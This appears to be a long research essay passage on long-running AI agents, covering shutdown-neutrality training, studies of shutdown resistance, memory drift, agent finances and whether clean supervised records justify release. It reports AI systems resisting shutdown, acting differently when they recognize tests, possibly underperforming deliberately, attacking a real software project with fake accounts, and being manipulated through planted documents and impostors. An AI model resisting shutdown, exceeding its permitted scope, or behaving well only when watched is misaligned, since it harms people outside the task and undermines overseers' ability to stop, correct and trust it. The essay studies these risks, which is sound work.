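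An agent's behavior also depends on what counts as a shutdown. Thornley suggests defining it as the moment when the agent receives a particular signal. An agent trained on this definition would be neutral about receiving the signal but could still take care to avoid crashes and accidents, which is useful in an agent meant to run for months. But an agent can also stop running because its keys expire or its host closes an unpaid account. Unless these also count as shutdowns in training, the agent may still have a reason to avoid them.

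POST does not remove the end effect in the games. If the bulletin agent is certain that it will stop on December 27, all its options have the same length, so it does whatever it values most in the time available. If it values only its own score in the exchange with the kelp agent, it still has a reason to be careless in the last week.

### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train this neutrality into small agents that collect coins on a grid. Each grid had a default time limit and a button that extended it. The agent played the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices, and earned less for choosing a length that it had already chosen often. The reward for a coin was

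λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, i is the number of the current attempt, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ was 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in its first four attempts. On the fifth attempt, the best result in a long run earns 0.9² = 0.81, and the best result in a short run earns 0.9⁻² = 1.23. The agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, so its best strategy is to choose at random and then collect as much as possible.

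The agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality on grids they had not seen in training. A score of 1 means choosing each of two lengths equally often. They collected about three-quarters of the coins available for the length they chose, which was 11% to 18% better than conventionally trained agents. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 0.96 for neutrality and a perfect 1.0 for collecting coins. These results show that the training can work on simple choices, but not that a language model running a bulletin for a year would stay neutral about being stopped.

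Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices performance. In one of the questions, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long run. A conventional agent always takes the 4. A neutral agent takes each option half the time and averages 3, but still gets the maximum score, because it is scored only on the coins available for the chosen length. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, but argue that an agent that always picked the longer run would be liable to resist shutdown.

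In practice, a POST agent wouldn't choose at random, because all its options would leave some chance of each possible run length. The drawback would be that it wouldn't spend effort just to keep running, even when its owner would want it to. That may be an advantage for an agent on a lease, since the biologist probably doesn't want the bulletin agent to spend its time trying to get its lease renewed.

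### What the early evidence of resistance showed

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks the evidence is too thin to show that people would struggle to stop an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad examines what was then the most comprehensive study, by Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

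Clearer instructions made the models much less likely to resist shutdown. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% after a further clarification, but dropped to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply.

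Thorstad concludes that most of the remaining problem lay with one model, in one study of one harmless task. That is a fair criticism of using the study to predict catastrophe, but it is less reassuring for operators of ordinary agents, who often write vague instructions. Three models continued past a shutdown warning most of the time until someone told them that stopping mattered more than finishing.

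### A broader test

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, have since tested seven newer models on a much wider range of work. Thornley, a co-author, has a stake in whether the problem is real. The team took recordings of coding agents, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model what it would do next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the system to check the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the authorized operator.

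The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real sessions with developers). The researchers took 50 recordings from each and tested six versions of the request at ten positions in every recording. With seven models, that made 63,000 tests. The requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to a notice that the task had been cancelled or had used 95% of its budget. Refusing, postponing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

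The first three columns of figures show the percentage of non-compliance when the model could check the signature. The fourth shows the result on Terminal-Bench when the request was unsigned plain text. The last shows how often a model wrongly stopped because of a fake request planted in a file or database result.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature | Stopped by a planted request |
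|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Across all models, agents did not comply with 0.8% of signed requests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. These rates are low, but at 3.6%, a company that told 200 agents to stop would still have about seven working.

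The right-hand columns show why the signature matters. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests on Terminal-Bench, but it was almost impossible to stop with a fake one. Gemini had the opposite problem and was easier to stop with a fake request. Some apparent resistance is therefore a sensible refusal to obey unverified text, because an agent that stopped for anyone would be easy to sabotage. Once Fable 5 could check the signature, its non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell to zero.

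### The reasons models gave

Some models did not comply even after the system had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses. Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the reasons the agents gave. In 39% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. In another 22%, the agent put the task first. On SWE-bench, agents described the work as nearly finished in 14% of non-compliant responses, but in about half they gave no reason and usually just continued with the task.

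Some of the failures look more like misunderstanding than defiance. When told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, Kimi replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" action. The researchers also point out that a model's statements don't prove why it acted.

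Agents were not consistently harder to stop near the end of a job. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% late. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked near the middle and then fell. On SWE-chat, it hardly changed.

These results address part of Thorstad's criticism. The evidence now covers real developers' work as well as a single artificial task, and it no longer comes mainly from Grok, whose newer version was among the most compliant. The results also support the view that clear, verifiable requests solve much of the problem. They don't show that an agent would resist in order to do serious harm, because the tasks were ordinary programming and the researchers blocked any commands the models tried to run.

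The test also begins only when the request arrives, so an agent that had talked its operator out of sending one would count as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues did not test agents pursuing hidden goals of their own, and models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

People may still be able to stop an agent that declines a request to stop. The biologist can kill the bulletin agent's process or let its keys expire, as long as the agent controls neither. Asking politely first gives the agent a chance to finish cleanly. The experiments suggest that the biologist should sign the request, state that it overrides the current task, and say what to do with a half-written issue. If the agent is still working a few minutes later, the biologist should revoke its keys.

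## What happens to agents that keep running

An agent that keeps running may change. The bulletin agent's notes grow every week, a new model may replace the old one, readers write in with requests and complaints, and the field the bulletin covers changes. Any of these could make its hundredth issue better or worse than its tenth. The available trials of working agents lasted weeks or a few months, so how an agent changes over several years is still mostly guesswork.

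### Faults that were there from the start

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break six agents. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account and access to the chat service Discord. It could edit its memory files and its own operating instructions. Two agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus and four on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches.

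Many of these failures had nothing to do with how long the agent had been running. The team set up an agent called Jarvis just for one test. It refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in its owner's email, but when the stranger asked for the email itself, it handed over the number and the bank details too. Jarvis had that fault from the first day. An agent that talks to more strangers will have more such leaks, so its incident log may make it look as if it is getting worse even if it hasn't changed.

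The study's longest failure also began with the original instruction. A researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and, without being asked, designed a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. By then the exchange had used about 60,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), roughly the length of a short novel. This cost little, but nothing in the instruction would have ended the exchange. In another test, Ash was asked to monitor a file and reported "Setup Complete!" after starting two background programs with no stopping condition.

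Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, and did not estimate how common they are. A creator could tell drift from a fault the agent started with by giving the same task several times to the long-running agent and to a fresh copy with the original files and the same model. If both fail equally often, the fault was there at the start. If the long-running agent fails more often, something it has accumulated is probably responsible. Neither this study nor the longer trials made that comparison, so they can rarely show that running for longer made an agent worse.

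### What builds up in memory

The Spore.fun experiment accidentally came close to such a comparison because two of its agents began with identical code. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, paid for its computing with the proceeds, and could create offspring if the token's total value reached $500,000. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced payments on the blockchain and interviewed two developers.

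The first two offspring, Adam and Eve, spent two weeks talking to different people online. A developer then proposed letting the community add features to their children. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its line, while Eve welcomed the idea. The project later set rules under which Adam's descendants would compete without protection from predatory traders, while Eve's would accept design proposals from people.

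Because the agents had the same code and model, Hu and Rong attribute the split to differences in memory. They don't treat it as evidence of intent. Memory is a plausible explanation, but language models also vary their answers by chance, so two fresh copies might have disagreed on the first day. Hu and Rong say the divergence can't be reproduced exactly. Asking each agent the same question many times would have been a better test.

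*OpenLife* measured divergence for longer, among six agents over about twelve weeks. The researchers converted the agents' self-directed writing into numerical representations of its content and calculated how distinct each agent's writing was from the others'. Distinctness rose from near zero in early April 2026 to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. But the agents remained hard to tell apart in their Discord conversations.

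The agents ran on four different models, which may account for some of the difference. In late April the researchers also removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and began describing the agents as "artificial life". The change therefore can't be attributed to memory alone. An agent that becomes distinctive also hasn't necessarily become worse, since a bulletin's readers might like it if the agent writing it develops an interest in seagrass genetics.

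Controlled tests isolate the effect of memory better. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models 105 professional tasks along with irrelevant memories of a user's personality, such as impatience or a liking for risk. The models chose worse settings for their tools 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke this fault, so it is presumably less common in ordinary use. A single stored preference might be enough to cause it, even early in an agent's run, but an agent that runs for months has more time to collect one.

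*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a slower process it calls semantic drift, in which an agent repeatedly condenses its notes and loses some of their meaning each time. The bulletin agent might record that two readers found one methods section too long, shorten this to "readers dislike methods", and eventually stop reporting how studies were done. If, hypothetically, each weekly rewrite preserved 98% of the details, only 0.98^52, or 35%, would survive a year. The paper illustrates semantic drift but doesn't measure how fast it happens. It also warns that an agent may learn a clumsy workaround for a technical problem and keep using it when a simpler method is available.

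*Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in agents' task completion rate and a 3.2-fold increase in their need for human help. Both figures come from a simulation, so they are weak evidence of how fast agents deteriorate in real use.

### A new model with an old history

An agent that runs for years will probably have its first model replaced. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that even a better model may continue its predecessor's mistakes.

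They had models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions told the model to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. The researchers measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

The drift score is 0 if all the money serves the goal and 1 if none does. A model with $80 of its $100 in profitable stocks and $20 in the others scores 0.2.

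Over 30 rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed zero or near-zero drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before answering usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

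In a related test, models inherited a long history of investing for low emissions, after which the goal had switched to profit. Many put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. Similarly, a new model running the bulletin might write accurate issues but leave its predecessor's errors on the website.

Menon and colleagues ran each version of the investment test only ten times, with models from 2025 or earlier. When they repeated the experiment in a simulated emergency room, an inherited history had a very different effect, so the results can't be used to estimate the risk in general. They are still a good reason for an operator to test a new model with the agent's actual records as well as on a clean task.

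A change of model can also alter an agent in ways that aren't recorded in its memory. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5 through the model developer's own service. When researchers asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, Quinn's replies broke off with "An unknown error occurred". An agent that reports news might suddenly be unable to cover some stories after switching to this service, and its owner would see only a technical fault.

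### Pressure from people and other agents

Shapira and colleagues showed how far one persistent person can push an agent. The agent, Ash, had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained, then rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash removed names from its memory, promised to leave the server and stopped answering other people, but it refused to delete its whole memory file. When Ash's owner told it that the server was Ash's own, it immediately agreed to stay.

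Another researcher influenced Ash for longer by getting an instruction into its memory. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to the document. Because the researcher could still edit the document, an outsider could now change Ash's behavior without having to persuade it again. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people the document listed as banned, and shared the link with another agent without being told to.

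This attack exploited a weakness Ash had from the beginning. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's document as the same kind of text, and can't reliably tell which has authority. Ash's memory made the effect of the attack last. In Spore.fun, people exploited the same weakness more crudely by repeating an insult until it filled the agent's memory and the agent began to use it.

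Agents can also become more careful after a bad experience or a warning from another agent. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira complied, but Doug refused. When they later compared notes, Doug warned that the request fitted a pattern of manipulation, and Mira said it would stop granting such requests. In *OpenLife*, an agent called liv accepted a digital key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking the sender. The agents then began recording how much they trusted each contact, and warned each other about a fraudulent marketplace. *OpenLife* doesn't report how many later mistakes this prevented, but a fresh copy would have had none of these warnings.

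### When the instruction no longer fits

An agent can go wrong without changing at all, because its surroundings change. Spore.fun's agents depended on the social network X for publicity, and in April 2025 X introduced a policy allowing it to restrict or suspend automated accounts it considered manipulative. Automated traders also began buying up new tokens the moment an agent launched them. The developers had to rewrite the launch procedure twice, although the project's rules were supposed to leave survival to the agents.

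Sometimes the agent has the new information and still acts on the old. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls this state drift, and counts a case as a failure only when the current fact was already in the text given to the model. If the bulletin agent keeps using the library's old web address when that text includes the new one, improving how it searches its notes won't help.

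State drift is hard to measure. An AI judge classified which failures counted as drift, and a second judge from another model family often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.37, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers found less drift than the first judge did.

Editing the instructions may not solve the problem. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed the main instruction to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and the version of Sonnet that reasons at length mostly did too. If the biologist changed the bulletin's subject from seagrass to mangroves, it would be worth checking the next few issues, or starting the agent with a shorter history. In the case imagined in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, the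 owner has died and nobody is there to check.

### Whether agents can pay their own way

An agent is easier to keep running indefinitely if it earns enough to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues doubted in April 2026 that agents could do so reliably, partly because the best agent they cited had completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. This benchmark consists of real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges count a job as completed if the agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's.

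That figure is now out of date. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Developers have released newer models since, so today's best rate is probably higher.

Completing a job is different from making a profit on it. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project and the other two models up to $50. If every attempt used its full budget, the cost per acceptable project would be:

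| Model | Budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost per acceptable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | about $950 |
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | about $600 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | about $800 |

These are upper limits, because many attempts cost less. Even so, the most capable model isn't necessarily the most profitable. A freelance agent would also struggle to keep clients if it failed on five jobs out of six, though it could do better by bidding only for work that suits it.

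The trials of agents that had to support themselves are less encouraging. The *OpenLife* agents started with a balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. From May 9 the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. The $5 that sami earned from its book was a third of one day's allowance. The researchers blame the agents' limited ability to find worthwhile work, as well as websites that require a phone number or a test to prove the user is human to open an account.

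Spore.fun's original agent did much better, with about $114,000 in its wallet in May 2025, but its money came from people speculating on its token. Its 13 descendants, over four generations, were all dead by then. Qu and colleagues also cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. A small agent with low costs and loyal subscribers, like the one that writes the bulletin, may break even. There is little evidence yet that an agent left to find its own income can keep earning it for long.

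### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a clearer instruction. Menon and colleagues told the models that the whole budget, including stocks they already held, had to serve the goal. This stopped GPT-5-mini from drifting after it inherited a bad history, but it made little difference to most other models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse. Dabas and colleagues found that neither defensive prompts nor filters for irrelevant memories fully prevented stored preferences from affecting unrelated tasks.

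Restarting an agent from a known state should remove drift that comes from its history. Several of the models that drifted after taking over from GPT-4o-mini did not drift when they started with a clean record. But none of the long trials compared agents reset on a schedule with agents that kept their memories, so they don't show how often a reset would be worthwhile.

A reset that clears an agent's mistakes may also erase its record of whom not to trust. One attack on Ash illustrates this risk. An impostor changed their display name to match the owner's, but Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the mismatch. There, Ash treated the impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and accepted a new administrator. An owner can reduce this risk by keeping security information,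 such as their permanent ID, in files the agent loads at every restart.

A reset also has to clear every place where information remains. After Ash removed the researchers' names from its memory files, it could still see them in the current conversation. Restoring an agent's tools can also take work. When Ash wiped its email setup to protect a stranger's secret, its owner had to reinstall the setup by hand.

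A more selective approach is to find the memory causing the problem. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes running the agent twice from the same point, once with a particular memory and once with it neutralized, then comparing the agent's next action and the eventual outcome. If neutralizing the memory prevents a security violation or allows a failed task to succeed, the memory was probably harmful.

This could be expensive for an agent with many notes. The bulletin agent spends $25 a month on model calls, or about $6 an issue, so rerunning an issue once for each of 100 notes would cost roughly $600. If a single note is causing the fault, the biologist could find it in about seven reruns, for around $40, by neutralizing half of the remaining notes each time. Random variation between runs would raise the cost, and the method could miss a fault that several notes cause together.

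If periodic review is automated, the reviewer could become too lenient just when the agent changes to a new model. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for AI models' work on freelance projects and calibrated it on older models, whose work it accepted about as often as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't support.

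The biologist could instead keep a copy of the agent's files from a month when the bulletin was good, and every three months run that copy on the current week's papers. Comparing its draft with the current agent's would take perhaps an hour and cost about $6 in model calls. If the older copy wrote the better issue, the biologist would know to check the notes the agent had added since.

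## Whether good conduct under supervision justifies release

The plan for handing the bulletin to the library first requires 20 issues without a serious error. This condition relies on the agent continuing to behave well after the biologist stops checking it. But a short record can miss rare faults, and release changes the agent's situation. Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test.

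### How much a clean record shows

Suppose an agent has the same chance, p, of a serious failure every day, and what happens on one day doesn't affect any other. The chance that it gets through n days without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at luck that would occur 5% of the time, so they set (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives

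p ≈ 3/n

After 300 days without a failure, the 95% upper bound on an agent's daily chance of failure is about 1%. At that rate, the agent would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.99^365) of failing at least once in the following year.

The bound is a worst case, not a forecast. An observer who first treated every daily failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would, after 300 clean days, put the chance of a failure in the next year at 55%. Someone with good reasons to expect a reliable agent would put it lower. But the record alone does not rule out the worst case, and waiting longer helps only slowly, because after n clean days, however large n is, the bound still allows a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next n days.

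| Highest acceptable chance of a failure in the next year | Clean days needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,600 | 4 |
| 10% | about 10,400 | 28 |
| 1% | about 109,000 | 298 |

For the bulletin, 20 clean issues give an upper bound of 14% on the chance that an issue is bad. At that rate, the library would get about seven bad issues in its first year.

Real records are usually weaker evidence than the formula suggests. If the biologist notices only half of the agent's failures, the upper bound on its daily failure rate after 300 apparently clean days is 2%. If an engineer connects a new model, the count should start again. Running ten copies of the agent for 30 days produces 300 days of records, but the copies may all have a fault that shows up only in their second month. A company that releases only the agents with clean records may also be selecting the lucky ones. If it supervises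 100 agents that each fail on 1% of days, it can expect about five to finish 300 days with clean records, even though those five are no better than the other 95.

### What changes on release

Even a very long record shows only how the agent behaved under the conditions in which it earned that record. Suppose the biologist corrected a wrong figure in three of the agent's 20 drafts. Subscribers saw 20 sound issues, but only 17 of the drafts were sound, and nobody will correct them once the agent publishes alone. The biologist should therefore count errors in the drafts rather than in the published issues.

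An agent with new powers also faces new attempts to deceive it. Few people have reason to deceive an agent that can only send a newsletter about seagrass. Once it controls the subscription money, somebody may send it a fake invoice, and its record doesn't show how it would respond. The biologist can test this by sending it a fake invoice first.

Supervised tests may not show whether some future agents are safe to release. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) considers long-term planning agents, which could plan far ahead much better than people can. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because they might prevent it from reaching its goal. Testing it with a real opportunity to do so is as dangerous as releasing it, but a sufficiently capable agent may recognize a fake opportunity, so passing that test is weak evidence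 that it is safe. The paper concludes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

A hypothetical calculation shows why good conduct under supervision cannot rule out a patient agent, meaning one that will misbehave only when nobody can stop it. Suppose the biologist initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is sound and never fails, a 15% chance that it is careless and fails on 1% of days, and a 5% chance that it is patient. After 300 clean days, the chance that it is careless drops below 1%, because a careless agent would probably have failed by then. The chance that it is patient rises to about 6% and would stay there after another 3,000 clean days, because a patient agent would have the same record as a sound one.

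Today's agents don't seem patient in this way. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It found recklessness and biased reasoning, but no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. An agent that misbehaves this openly will probably also misbehave in tests, so testing it is worthwhile. But Cohen and colleagues' argument is about more capable systems, so evidence from present ones doesn't refute it.

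Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, accepts that testing is either dangerous or unreliable, and adds that an agent might behave well until a date by which people will have deployed it. Osogami disagrees with Cohen and colleagues about which agents to restrict. Cohen and colleagues suggest only one specific measure, the amount of computing used in training, but an agent can get much of its planning ability from computing it does while it works. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of T actions if sequences of up to T − 1 had proved to carry very low risk.

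That keeps each extension small but requires a lot of evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one sequence in 1,000 ends badly takes about 3,000 clean runs, by the 3/n bound. An agent that intends to misbehave later could also pass every run, because it loses nothing by waiting for a longer sequence.

### When models recognize a test

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in one run it attacked a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

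Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. They summarized the model's work until just before it submitted the code, then added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 details, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section with the words DO NOT ATTACK, the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

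Yet when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it needed about four of the details to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they gave that answer, although for some of them the gap between answer and action nearly disappeared when the researchers reworded the question. Interviewing an agent is therefore a poor way to decide whether to release it.

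The newer Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing whether it acts as intended and respects its limits.

They found the same difficulty in a larger test with 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

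| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
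| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Opus 5.5 completed 300 runs without a failure, so the 3/n bound puts its failure rate below 1% per run. But the runs were 100 exercises, each run three times. If repeats of an exercise nearly always have the same result, the 300 runs provide little more information than 100 trials, and the bound is closer to 3%.

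Both figures also apply outside a test only if the model behaves the same way there. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the fall in attacks to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which gives some independent support to the training explanation. Both explanations may be partly right, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement would remain if the models stopped suspecting a test.

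GPT-5.5's clean record is also doubtful because, when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of the attack. It might have gone further with better tools or more skill. The OpenAI models that followed it, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attacked in 7% and 32% of runs, respectively. A creator who gives an agent new accounts and money may remove the obstacles that kept its record clean.

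An agent that recognizes a simulation can behave worse in it than it would in real work, as well as better. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it believed the targets were real. Agents can also mistake real work for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. Mythos 5 called the real maintainer a "persona" while attacking the project. An agent that is careless when it thinks its work is simulated may therefore remain careless after release.

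### How well tests predict conduct elsewhere

Results from one test can be a poor guide even to another test. In an Anthropic exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. In UK AISI's 100 exercises, the latter two had attacked in only 1% and 0.3% of runs. In Anthropic's replays of the July incident, which Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models in 0% to 13%. The figures don't contradict each other, because the tests counted different actions in different situations. But a creator who saw only the 0.3% figure for Mythos 5.1 would reach a very different decision about releasing it than one who saw only the 30% figure.

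In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had affected real systems. It says its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment that severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It calls designing tests that represent a model's conduct in deployment an open research problem.

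One of the four incidents shows that a single good outcome can be misleading. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized the target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time.

More realistic tests should help. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) described test runs that models could not reliably tell from real deployment data. Later that month, however, UK AISI reported that every model in a new round of tests could reliably tell the test scenarios from deployment data when asked. In another experiment, listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an agent inside a sealed test environment identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

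Anthropic now bases some tests on real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, but it warns that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also warns that a model could deliberately underperform to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. A staged release offers an agent both rewards for looking harmless.

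A failed test is more informative than a passed one because a model has little reason to fake an attack on a stranger. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad conduct seriously even when the model has written that the scenario is not real.

### How users extend autonomy

Most people who give an agent more freedom don't calculate a bound. The best data on what they do come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent act without approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%.

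Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who have had around ten sessions. They seem to check fewer actions in advance and instead step in when something looks wrong. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The growth was steady across model releases, so it probably reflects growing trust and more ambitious tasks as well as better models.

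Anthropic calls the pattern a steady accumulation of trust, but notes that some users may just be changing a default setting they dislike. People who had a bad early experience may also have stopped using the product, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. The study measures how much freedom people give the agent, not whether the agent deserved it. A user who has seen 750 sessions without a serious failure can put an upper bound of 0.4% on the chance of one per session. That may be low enough for code that the user can restore from the previous day's copy.

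Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That supports giving the agent longer tasks, but with a failure rate that high, it does little to justify leaving the results unchecked.

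### Steps that a creator can undo

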